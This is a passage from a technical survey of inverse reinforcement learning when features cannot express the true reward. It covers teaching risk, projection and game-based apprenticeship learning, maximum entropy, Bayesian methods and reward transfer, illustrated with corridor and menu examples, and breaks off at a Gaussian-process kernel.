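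Matching also limits how far a learner can outperform the expert. Syed and Schapire remove this limit by assuming that the user knows, for each feature, whether more of it is good or bad. Their guarantee is then the expert's return plus a surplus, minus the errors. The surplus is the amount by which the best policy beats the expert under the least favourable weights, and it is never negative. In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced those figures, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

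A large surplus can make up for a poor set of features, but assuming a wrong sign can create representation error even when the features are adequate, because the error is measured using only weights with the assumed signs. Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the sign is in doubt. If the user does this for every feature, the surplus is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

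Someone who discards the matching policy and plans with the recovered weights needs a different bound. Suppose the recovered reward differs from the true one by at most e in any state. Every policy's return then differs by at most e/(1 − γ) between the two rewards, so the planner's policy falls short of the best possible return by at most 2e/(1 − γ). This bound has the same form as the earlier one, but e is the error of the recovered reward, which can be much larger than ‖ε‖∞, the error of the closest reward in the span. The user may rescale the recovered reward or add a constant to it to make e as small as possible.

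How often a wrong reward does harm depends on how hard the planner optimises it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, blended true rewards with unrelated random ones in small simulated environments and trained policies on the blends. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. They also derived a stopping rule for users who can put an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the one used for training, treated as vectors. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment.

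Another approach requires the learner to match more than feature expectations. If a learner produced every trajectory with the same probability as the expert, it would have the expert's return under any reward, whether or not that reward lies in the span of the features. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) control the loss directly when the reward used to judge the learner belongs to the class that the learner fits. Otherwise, they bound it through the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions. Matching feature expectations can leave this distance large, since the coin-flip policy matches them but never produces the expert's trajectory.

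For linear rewards and a learner that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, there is a proven guarantee that holds even when no reward in the span of the features explains the expert. The divergence between expert and learner is at most a constant times the smallest divergence that any reward in the class achieves, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The learner cannot achieve less than this smallest divergence, and only better features can lower it.

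Some theory of misspecification does not cover a true reward that the features cannot express. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows the expert's policy to lie outside the learner's policy class, but still assumes that the true reward belongs to the reward class.

### Teaching risk

The residual is measured state by state, but in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure the gap in terms of weights. They assume the true reward is linear in a full list of k features, R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1. The learner receives only Mφ(s), where M is a matrix they call its worldview. M may drop some features or combine several into one.

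Some changes in the features have no effect on what the learner receives. These are the directions v with Mv = 0, known as the kernel of M. The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can gain along a hidden direction of length 1:

ρ = max w\*·v over all v with Mv = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The teaching risk ρ equals the length of the part of w\* that lies in the kernel of M. If M only drops features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the dropped features' squared weights. With two features weighted 0.8 and 0.6, a learner that lacks the second has a teaching risk of 0.6. The risk is 0 when the learner can express the true reward and 1 when its features capture none of that reward.

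Haug and colleagues bound the loss as follows. Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within δ, as measured in the learner's own features. Then

loss < δ/σ + ρ·diam,

where diam is the largest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which M stretches a direction perpendicular to the kernel, so it converts a distance in the learner's features into one in the full features.

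The proof writes the difference between the teacher's and the learner's full feature expectations as the sum of a visible part, perpendicular to the kernel, and a hidden part inside it. The visible part has length less than δ/σ, and since w\* has length 1, it changes the return by less than δ/σ. The hidden part has length at most diam, and by the definition of teaching risk it changes the return by at most ρ times its length. Adding these two limits gives the bound.

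Their own example also uses a row of five cells, but the agent must move left or right at every step and is equally likely to start in any cell. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before scaling. The learner's only feature indicates whether the agent is in the central cell. That cell has a reward of zero, so the feature captures none of the true reward and the teaching risk is 1.

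The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, while its mirror image goes left and then alternates between the first two. Both pass through the central cell equally often and equally early, so the learner cannot tell them apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy has a value of about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2.

A teacher who knows the learner's limits can improve the learner's worst case by demonstrating a policy with a lower return. Suppose the teacher walks to the centre and alternates between cells 3 and 4, for a return of about 2.1. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between cells 2 and 3 and has a return of −2.1. The teacher gives up 4.1 of its own return and improves the learner's worst case by the same amount. An expert who is unaware of the learner's limits would have no reason to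 do this, so recordings of ordinary expert behaviour don't offer this protection.

The corridors with a prize fit the same framework if the full list has one feature per cell. The table converts Haug and colleagues' bound back to a prize of 10 and assumes an exact match.

| | Prize at the end, start in cell 1 | Prize in the middle, start in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's return | 65.61 | 100 |
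| Largest residual, ‖ε‖∞ | 3.75 | 5 |
| Bound from the residual | 75 | 100 |
| Same, with the first step cancelled | 67.5 | 90 |
| Teaching risk, ρ | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Bound from the teaching risk | 80.5 | 113.8 |
| Largest actual loss | 0 | 90 |

In these examples, the teaching risk gives the looser bound. That bound multiplies two worst cases, the most damaging hidden direction and the largest distance between policies, and there may be no pair of policies that has both.

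The value of ρ also depends on how the full feature list is written. The true reward in either corridor can be described with three features: the constant, the cell number and an indicator for the prize cell. All the weight is then on the indicator, which the learner lacks, so the teaching risk is 1 in both corridors, even though neither the learner nor the environment has changed. Teaching risks are therefore comparable only between learners measured against the same list with the same scaling. Computing the risk also requires the true weights, which a teacher may have but someone running inverse reinforcement learning on recordings does not.

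### Teaching risk and performance in experiments

Haug and colleagues tested how well the risk predicts performance on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks of four cells. Each block had its own feature and a random reward weight. The learner received between 1 and 100 numbers, each a random combination of the 100 true features, and the experimenters drew five sets of combinations for each set size. The learner then ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to match an optimal teacher. The experimenters scored its policy under the true reward, from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best.

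As the teaching risk fell, the scores became less spread out. At high risk some learners did badly, but many did well, and Haug and colleagues describe their bound as overly conservative. A worst-case bound is expected to look conservative when tested on random cases, because a random blend is unlikely to hide exactly the direction in which the teacher and the learner differ, whereas a designer who forgets a feature that drives the expert's choices does hide that direction.

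Random views also need to be large before the risk becomes small. If the blends favour no direction, a learner that receives ℓ numbers has an average squared risk of 1 − ℓ/100. The root-mean-square risk is therefore about 0.71 with 50 numbers and falls to 0.3 with 91. A person who picks the features with the largest weights can reach 0.3 with far fewer.

According to the conference version by Haug and colleagues, the experiments used discount factors γ of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With less discounting, learners did well even at high risk. Their explanation is that a patient agent only needs to know where some good block is, because it can walk a long way to reach it, while an impatient one has to find the good blocks nearby. The experiments score performance relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap grows with γ, as does the bound on the loss through its factor 1/(1 − γ),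 so the learners' good scores need not conflict with the bound.

### Can the optimal policy still look optimal?

Haug and colleagues also claim, in their Proposition 1, that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The first corridor is a counterexample. Its teaching risk is 0.63, but a reward equal to the cell number still makes the expert's policy uniquely optimal.

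The proposition assumes that the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve is a solid region with a smooth boundary. Haug and colleagues describe this assumption as technical and needed only for the proofs, but the conclusion depends on it.

For example, the achievable set might be a disc, with the learner receiving only the horizontal coordinate. The optimal policy is the point on the rim furthest in the direction of w\*. If w\* has any vertical component, that point is neither the leftmost nor the rightmost point of the disc. Other policies then have larger and smaller horizontal coordinates, so the optimal policy cannot be best under any nonzero weight on that coordinate. The general proof is the same argument in more dimensions.

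If the disc is replaced with a diamond that has corners at the top, bottom, left and right, the right-hand corner is the furthest point in the direction of w\* for every w\* within 45 degrees of pointing right. The true weights can therefore have a vertical component, and so a teaching risk, of up to 0.71 without moving the optimal policy from that corner. A positive weight on the horizontal coordinate alone makes the same corner optimal. On the disc, any vertical component moves the optimal policy away from the far right.

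Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. They show that in a finite problem the achievable set of these frequencies is a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions. It is the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy. The corridor has five cells and three actions, so there are 3⁵ = 243 deterministic policies and the polytope has at most 243 corners. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the frequencies, so the set of achievable feature expectations is also a polytope.

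Haug and colleagues assume that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. They define their environments with finitely many states and actions, so with two or more features the boundary is never smooth. The corridors also break the assumption in another way. With one feature per cell, the five feature expectations always add up to 10, so the set is flat and has no interior.

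If every state has some chance of being the starting state, the rewards that keep a given corner optimal form the feasible set from the previous section. Features pass the strict check when their span includes a reward in the interior of that set. In the first corridor, the true reward is about 39 degrees from the nearest reward in the span. That nearest reward increases linearly and keeps the expert's policy optimal. In the second corridor, the angle is about 63 degrees and the nearest reward is constant. No expressible reward there makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, which is close to what the proposition predicts.

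The angle alone does not determine whether the features pass the strict check. Suppose a third corridor has rewards of 1, 2, 3, 5.2 and 5 and the same two features. Its reward is the cell number, with 1.2 added in the fourth cell. The teaching risk is only 0.12, with one full feature per cell. But the expert now goes to the fourth cell and stays there, and no reward that follows a sloping line makes that optimal. The features therefore fail the strict check, even though the risk is a fifth of what it was in the first corridor, where they passed.

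Small risk does limit how much performance is lost when the learner fails. Starting in the fourth cell, the expert earns 52. An agent that plans with a linearly increasing reward steps to the last cell and stays there, earning 50.2. A learner that only matches feature expectations can do worse. If it chooses with equal probability between settling in the last cell and settling in the third, it matches the expert's feature expectations exactly but earns 41.2, a loss of 10.8. No matching policy can lose more here, because it earns the same as the expert from the linear part of the reward and can lose only on the bump.

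Haug and colleagues prove a more general form of this reassurance that does not need a smooth boundary. The true reward weights w\* are the sum of a visible part, which the learner's features can express, and a hidden part, which has length ρ. The expert's policy is optimal under the whole of w\*. If another policy beats it under the visible part, the hidden part must cancel that advantage, and it can cancel at most ρ·diam. So under the visible part, the expert falls short of the best policy by at most ρ·diam. The published theorem rescales the learner's weights to length 1, which multiplies this limit by ‖M‖/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any direction.

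The theorem guarantees that the learner can express some reward under which the expert is nearly optimal, but that reward may be useless. In the second corridor, the visible part of the true reward is 2 in every cell, so the expert is exactly optimal under it, but so is the policy that flips a coin and walks away from the prize.

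## Fitting the weights when no reward in the span is right

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms still return a policy, weights, or both when the features cannot express the true reward, because their calculations do not use that reward. Some algorithms match the expert's feature expectations, some guard against the least favourable weights, and some maximise the probability of the recorded choices.

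### Projection and max-margin

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has two versions, and both build a list of policies one round at a time. The projection version has five steps, in which μ_E denotes the expert's feature expectations.

1. Pick any starting policy, compute its feature expectations and call them μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄.
3. Stop if the length of w is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and its feature expectations μ.
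5. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ, and return to step 2.

The point μ̄ is always a weighted average over the policies on the list, so a mixture of those policies achieves it. The max-margin version instead chooses reward weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, and it stops when that margin is small.

Both versions always stop. In step 4 the planner could pick the expert's own policy, so the policy it picks has at least as high a return under w. The new point μ is therefore at least as far as μ_E in the direction of w, and moving μ̄ towards it shortens the distance to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng use this to bound the number of rounds in terms of the number of features, the discount factor and the tolerance. The proof requires only that some policy or mixture achieves μ_E, which the expert's policy does. It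 doesn't use the true reward, and Abbeel and Ng state that the expert need not be optimal for any reward in the span.

Termination is therefore no sign that the features are adequate. If the distance does not shrink, the cause is usually something other than inadequate features. With few demonstrations, the estimate of μ_E may be a point that no policy can achieve. The same can happen when the expert acts on information that is missing from the recorded state and that also affects what happens next.

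The corridor with the prize in the third cell shows how badly a normal run can end. The agent starts in that cell. Every policy matches the expert on the constant feature, so only the cell number matters, and the expert's discounted total for it is 30.

- The starting policy is "always right", with a total of 47.1. The weight on the cell number is 30 − 47.1 = −17.1.
- Under a negative weight the best policy goes left and stays at the end, for a total of 12.9.
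- The expert's 30 lies exactly halfway between 47.1 and 12.9. The point μ̄ moves to 30, the weights become zero and the algorithm stops.

The matching mixture gives each policy a probability of one half. This is the coin-flip policy from the previous section, which earns 10 where the expert earns 100. The max-margin version also returns this policy. After one round, the algorithm's measured distance to the expert is zero, the best possible value.

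The weights are no better a guide, because they depend on the starting policy even when the demonstrations are the same. The only non-zero weight in this run is −17.1, which suggests that the expert likes the left end. It would have been +17.1 if the run had started from "always left". If the run had started from "always stay", the algorithm would have stopped at once and returned the expert's own policy.

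Step 2 also gives a positive weight to every feature on which the expert scores higher than the current mixture, whether the expert wants that feature or it only accompanies something the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng's driving data contain a likely example. One demonstrator set out only to hit as many cars as possible, yet the recovered weight on the middle lane was 0.0395 higher than the weight on the left lane, a difference about a sixth the size of the 0.2340 weight on a collision. The demonstrator spent roughly 47 per cent of the drive in the middle lane and 6 per cent in the left. Two minutes of driving can't show whether the demonstrator preferred the middle lane itself or was there to hit the cars in it.

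### Weights chosen by an opponent

Syed and Schapire recast the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the policy look worst relative to the expert. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and start out equal. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights. It then shrinks every weight, with the largest reductions on the features where the new policy does best relative to the expert, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The output is a mixture that picks each round's policy with equal probability.

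These weights show where the learner lags behind the expert, but they do not estimate what the expert wants.

In the same corridor, a user who doesn't know whether high cell numbers are good would supply both the cell number and its negative as features. In the first round the two features have equal weights, which cancel, so every policy ties. If the planner breaks ties by going right, the weight shifts to the negative feature, the second policy goes left, and the weights become equal again. After any even number of rounds, the output is again the coin flip.

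If the user supplies only the cell number as a feature and declares that higher is better, the opponent has no choice of weights. The algorithm then sends the learner to the right-hand end. The learner beats the expert by 17.1 on that feature but earns 10 instead of 100.

A version of the algorithm that uses no demonstrations shows how much the declared signs contribute. Syed and Schapire ran it in their driving simulator, where the three features stand for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It drove as fast as it could without crashing or leaving the road. That is sensible driving given those three features, but it came entirely from the features and their signs.

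Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds of the game with a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. Its main unknowns are how often, with discounting, the learner takes each action in each state, and its solution is one policy instead of a mixture. They also showed how to convert any mixture into a single policy with the same frequencies. The conversion therefore preserves the return under every reward, including rewards outside the span, so it cannot improve a bad mixture. The coin-flip mixture, for example, becomes a policy that steps left or right at random from the middle cell and heads outwards everywhere else, and it still earns 10.

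### Maximum entropy

Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and which one the projection method finds depends on where it starts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's average feature totals. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the path's total of each feature. Fitting w means maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient used to adjust the weights is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the fit is finished when the two are equal.

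Gleave and Toyer instead derive the weights as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the matching condition. Each weight measures how strongly the reward must bias otherwise random behaviour to reproduce the expert's feature averages. It reflects what the expert values only if the features can express the true reward.

When the prize is in the middle of the corridor, an agent that goes left, stays or goes right with equal probability has an average cell number of 3 by symmetry. Its discounted total is therefore 30, the same as the expert's, so the fit returns a weight of zero and a random walk. The random walk often returns to the prize and earns about 31, which is better than the coin flip's 10 but far below 100. The zero weight implies that the expert has no preference among cells, although the expert never leaves the third one.

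An older method, maximum margin planning, at least runs into trouble in such cases. According to Ziebart and colleagues, it has serious drawbacks when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This often happens when the expert is imperfect or the planner's model leaves out part of the situation. Maximum entropy gives every demonstration some positive probability, so it can still fit the weights when the expert is imperfect. It can also fit them when the features are inadequate.

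Matching the averages can leave much of the behaviour unexplained in real data too. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Given the start and destination of new trips, the model's most likely route covered at least 90 per cent of the driver's route in 53 per cent of cases. This was the best result among the methods they compared; predicting the fastest route reached the same overlap in 43 per cent of cases. Missing features such as traffic may explain some of the remaining failures, but so may differences between drivers, and the figures do not separate the two.

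### A missing feature in a single choice

A one-step choice can show how a missing feature distorts a fitted weight. Suppose a person picks a meal from a menu. The feature φ₁ is 1 if the meal is expensive, and φ₂ is 1 if it is good. The true reward is −φ₁ + 2φ₂, so the person dislikes paying but cares more about quality. The person is noisily optimal, choosing each meal with probability proportional to exp(reward). The feature list includes φ₁ but not φ₂.

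There are four possible meals:

- A is cheap and poor, with a reward of 0.
- B is expensive and good, with a reward of 1.
- C is expensive and poor, with a reward of −1.
- D is cheap and good, with a reward of 2.

If the menu has only A and B, the person picks B 73 per cent of the time. A reward of w·φ₁ gives B a probability of exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)), which equals 73 per cent when w = +1. This fit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but its positive weight implies that the person enjoys paying, when the true weight is −1.

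With C on the menu as well, the person chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 24.5, 66.5 and 9 per cent. The two expensive meals have the same φ₁, so the fitted model must choose them equally often. The average of φ₁ is 0.755, and matching it requires

2exp(w)/(1 + 2exp(w)) = 0.755,

which gives w = 0.43. The model chooses B and C 37.8 per cent of the time each. It matches the person's average price exactly, but its good and bad expensive meals cancel out, and it earns an average of 0 where the person earns 0.575.

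| Menu | Fitted weight on price (true weight −1) | Person's average reward | Fitted model's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A, B, C | +0.43 | 0.575 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | −1 | 1.493 | 0.731 |

The last row adds D, so that good and poor meals are equally available at both prices. The fit now recovers the true weight of −1. It still loses half the reward, because it assigns the same reward to a good meal and a poor one at the same price.

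The fitted weight changes from row to row, although the person's taste does not, because quality goes with price to a different degree on each menu. On the first menu the two always go together, so the fitted weight on price is its true weight plus the whole weight of quality, −1 + 2 = +1. In general, if φ₂ equals cφ₁ plus a constant for every option, the fitted weight on price is −1 + 2c, which has the wrong sign whenever c is above one half. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

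The first and last rows also show that a model can behave well with a wrong weight or badly with a right one. With two meals, the weight has the wrong sign but the model loses nothing, while with four the weight is exactly right but the model loses 0.76. The two-meal fit is therefore better for copying the person's choices, and the four-meal fit is better for learning whether the person minds paying.

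### Bayesian methods and certainty

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, describes a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The method starts from a prior, the user's beliefs before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded choices under each candidate reward. The resulting posterior is wide when many rewards explain the data and narrow when few do. Its width shows the user how uncertain the answer is among the candidate rewards, but this doesn't necessarily protect against poor features.

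On the menu of A, B and C, with price as the only feature and a fairly flat prior, the posterior is centred near 0.43. Its standard deviation after n choices is about 2.3/√n, which is 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. After 100 typical choices, the data are about seven billion times as likely under a weight of 0.43 as under the true weight of −1. A prior that puts more probability on negative weights only delays the concentration near 0.43. If the prior rules out positive weights, the posterior concentrates at zero, the nearest weight allowed.

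The posterior does stay wide when the features can express the true reward but the data can't identify it. If quality is put back on the feature list and the menu is again A and B, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which must be close to 1. Weights of −1 on price and 2 on quality fit as well as 1 and 0, and the posterior stays spread out along all such pairs however many meals the person orders. Removing the quality feature fixes its weight at zero, so the posterior collapses onto a weight of +1 for price. The width of a posterior therefore measures uncertainty among the rewards in the span and doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

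### Neural-network rewards

Maximum entropy fitting amounts to maximising a probability, so the reward does not have to be linear. Gleave and Toyer explain that a user can replace w·φ(s) with a non-linear function, such as a neural network, and fit its parameters in the same way. This removes errors caused by the reward's functional form. For example, a network that receives the cell number can output a reward that peaks in the third cell, which can match the behaviour of the expert who stays there.

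A network does not replace a missing feature. If it receives only the price, it assigns the same reward to B and C, because their inputs are identical. For any function of the price, only the difference in reward between an expensive meal and a cheap one affects the fit here, and the best-fitting difference is again 0.43.

Some networks take raw observations such as images as input, so nobody has to write a feature list. They can still miss whatever the observations leave out. Correlated quantities are also a harder problem for these networks, because an image contains many things that accompany the cause of a choice. If every good meal in the data is expensive, a network given both price and quality cannot be trained to tell which of them matters.

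### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans make a general argument about misspecified models, meaning models that cannot represent the truth. Machine learning is good at improving predictions of observed quantities, but the data in inverse reinforcement learning contain only actions, not the reward. If no setting of the model is correct, the setting that predicts actions best may have a badly wrong reward.

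In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if it is right about how the tasks lead to the goal. If it gets two days wrong, it scores below the model with the wrong reward. The longer a goal takes to reach, the smaller the difference in predictive accuracy between the two models. If the feature list includes the task but not the goal, the inferred reward is bound to be wrong, for the same reason that the diner appears to enjoy paying. The mistake would also show up outside the data, because the model predicts that the person will continue the task even after a short cut to the goal appears.

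Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of how someone works usually point to a goal, so a model that captures the goal should eventually predict those details better than other models. They answer with a precedent from language modelling, where models built on the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word less well than models without it. This shows that a model closer to the real mechanism can predict less well, but not how often that happens when the task is to infer rewards.

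Whether the failure can be detected seems to depend on which menus are in the data. When A, B and C are available, the person picks B more than seven times as often as C, but the fitted model gives them equal probability, so the failure is visible to anyone who checks individual choices and not just averages. When only A and B are available, the wrong reward predicts every choice as well as the true one, so no test of the fit could detect the error.

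### Poor features and other kinds of misspecification

Much of Steinhardt and Evans's essay concerns a different fault, a wrong behavioural model. They simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After she has waited six days, an algorithm that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to the result being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the task, the estimate returns almost to where it began, because the algorithm now attributes the whole sequence to noise. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The reward has the right form throughout this simulation, so the error comes from how the first algorithm connects reward to action.

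Extra features can hide this kind of fault. A feature for working close to the deadline would let a noisily optimal model fit Alice's behavior well, but the fitted reward would imply that she likes working at the last minute. Someone who sees a bad fit should therefore check which assumption failed before adding features.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the most complete theory of wrong behavioural models. It analyses how far the expert may depart from the assumed model before the recovered reward ranks policies differently from the true one. Under Boltzmann rationality, a wrong value of β does not change the ranking. For example, if the diner is twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes, and both features are on the list, the fitted weights are −2 and 4 instead of −1 and 2. Maximum causal entropy is similarly robust to a wrong weight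 on the bonus for randomness. If the recovered reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one, Boltzmann rationality is robust to any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, while exact optimality is not robust to any departure.

Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), reaches more pessimistic conclusions. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards give the same ranking of all policies. They prove that for any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, there are true rewards for which the distance between the inferred and true rewards reaches about 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. These worst-case results do not establish how large the error is for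 a typical reward.

Neither paper covers a true reward that the features cannot express. Both allow the user to restrict the class of rewards. The 2023 paper gives rewards linear in some features as an example and reports that its results are largely unaffected. But both papers assume that the true reward belongs to the restricted class, and that some reward in the class reproduces the observed policy under the assumed behavioural model. With the menu of A and B, only the first assumption fails, since the price alone reproduces the choices. With the menu of A, B and C, both fail. Anyone relying on these theorems for linear rewards has to establish separately that the features are adequate.

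There is also a tradeoff between the two kinds of error. The results about discount factors and transition probabilities rely on pairs of very different rewards that produce the same behaviour, for example because they differ by potential shaping. A short feature list may exclude one member of each such pair, which would make the inference less sensitive to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate raise this possibility and add that it helps only if the true reward remains in the class. A shorter list, however, is more likely to exclude the true reward.

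*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* studies a third kind of misspecification, in which the learner cannot behave as the expert does. A self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it must act in the environment to learn which ones are serious. To save time, some algorithms let the learner practise from states that the expert visited. This can waste effort, because a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get there. Practice works better if it also covers states that the learner can reach with good policies of its own.

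One guarantee in the paper needs neither features nor a reward class. It applies to a method that picks, from a finite set of policies, the one whose frequencies of states and actions are closest to the expert's. For any reward between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest such distance in the set, plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. The method requires known transition probabilities, and the guarantee does not bound the computation needed for the search.

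The diner's menu shows how this fault differs from a poor feature list. If the learner can tell B from C but cannot express the difference in its reward, better features help. If it cannot tell them apart when it orders, it needs better perception.

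## Reusing the recovered reward in a changed environment

In the five-cell corridor with the prize at the end, a reward equal to the cell number makes the expert's policy optimal, even though that reward is wrong for the other four cells. No choice in that corridor reveals the error, but a changed environment can require comparisons that the corridor did not.

### A corridor with three more cells

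Suppose the corridor gains three cells beyond the prize, so the true reward becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). The expert still walks to the fifth cell and stays there. The recovered reward assigns 6, 7 and 8 to the new cells, because its weight on the cell number applies to them too. An agent that plans with this reward walks past the prize and stays in the eighth cell. Starting in the fifth cell, the agent earns 10, while the expert earns 100. From any cell further left, it earns a tenth of the expert's return, and from the new cells it earns nothing.

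This fault could not show up in the old corridor. The fifth cell there was next to the end wall, so moving right from it had the same result as staying, and the strict check skips comparisons between actions with identical results. In the longer corridor, staying in the fifth cell is worth 50 under the recovered reward, and moving right is worth 74.39.

Choosing other weights does not help, because a positive weight on the cell number makes the agent leave the fifth cell to the right, and a negative one makes it leave to the left. The same two features therefore pass the strict check with five cells but fail it with eight.

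Adding a third feature, which is 1 in the prize cell and 0 elsewhere, lets the features express the true reward. Demonstrations from the five-cell corridor would still fit both the cell number and the prize indicator, so an algorithm could return either. Transfer can therefore fail because the features cannot express the true reward, or because the demonstrations do not distinguish it from other rewards the features can express. Demonstrations from more environments can fix the second problem but not the first.

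### Chance and delay

The recovered reward can also fail without any new cells. Suppose the agent can either stay permanently in the fourth cell or toss a coin that places it permanently in either the fifth cell or the first.

| Offer | True reward per step | Recovered reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth cell for certain | 0 | 4 |
| Fifth or first cell at even odds | 5 on average | 3 on average |

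The expert tosses the coin, but an agent with the recovered reward takes the certain place and earns nothing. With a weight w on the cell number and a constant c, the recovered reward is 4w + c for the certain place and 3w + c on average for the coin toss. Any positive weight therefore leads the agent to choose wrongly, and the original corridor required a positive weight.

The recovered reward never ranks a worse cell above a better one. That is enough if the agent is choosing a cell to stay in permanently and can reach any of the options immediately and with certainty. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent has to compare average rewards, which depend on how far apart the rewards are. The true reward of the fourth cell is no higher than that of the first, but its recovered reward is three quarters of the way from that of the first cell to that of the fifth. The agent will therefore give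 up the fourth cell for a gamble between the fifth and the first only if the chance of the fifth is above 75 per cent, while the expert would accept any chance at all.

Delay has a similar effect, because discounting also weights one reward against another. Suppose the agent can either go to the fourth cell at once or wait n steps in the first cell and then go to the fifth. Under the true reward, waiting is always better. Under the recovered reward, waiting is worth 10 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ and the fourth cell is worth 40, so the agent will wait two steps but not three. The original corridor has no lotteries, and each step towards the prize also raises the cell number, so the right order was enough there.

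### Small changes can matter

Skalse and Abate prove that robust transfer of a recovered reward cannot be guaranteed when the transition probabilities change, however slightly. For models that cannot detect potential shaping, they prove the same for changes in the discount factor.

In the five-cell corridor, the rewards (−100, 3, −50, 5, 10) make the expert's policy optimal when the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent in the second cell earns 3 a step by staying, while moving on is worth the equivalent of 3.55 a step. If γ falls to 0.89, moving on is worth only 2.91 a step, because the lower γ shrinks the later prize more than the earlier penalty in the third cell. The agent then stays in the second cell and earns nothing under the true reward, while the expert would earn about 64.

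A new starting state can be an exception if the recovered reward explains the expert's action in every state, including those missing from the recordings. Skalse and Abate note that if such a reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, it keeps them whatever the distribution of starting states. But Skalse and colleagues show that recordings of an optimal policy leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the policy does not visit, except that the reward must not make entering those states attractive.

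Suppose every recording starts in the third cell. The rewards (9, 0, 0, 0, 10) then explain the expert's behavior perfectly, because the two ends are equally far away and the right end has the larger reward. An agent that starts in the second cell with these rewards turns left, since the 9 is one step away and the 10 is three. Its return under the true reward is 0, while the expert's would be 72.9.

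Errors from limited data also carry over to the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using demonstrations from one environment to plan in another. The first estimates the reward and then plans with it as if it were known, which passes the estimate's error directly into the new plan. The second solves the equations for the old and new environments together. This removes the first-order effect of one part of the error, the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy the old environment's equations. A small error of this kind then has a much smaller effect on the plan, although other sampling errors remain.

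Both procedures have the same solution when data are unlimited, so the joint procedure's only advantage is in handling sampling error. The joint procedure also needs data from the old environment that cover the states the best policy will visit in the new environment. Recordings from the five-cell corridor cannot meet this condition for an agent that starts in the eighth cell. Many rewards explain the expert's behavior, so the user also has to pick one by specifying the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

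### An experiment on new maps

In 2011, Levine and colleagues tested whether a more flexible reward transfers better than a linear one. Their method lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features. It models that function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel defines similarity:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

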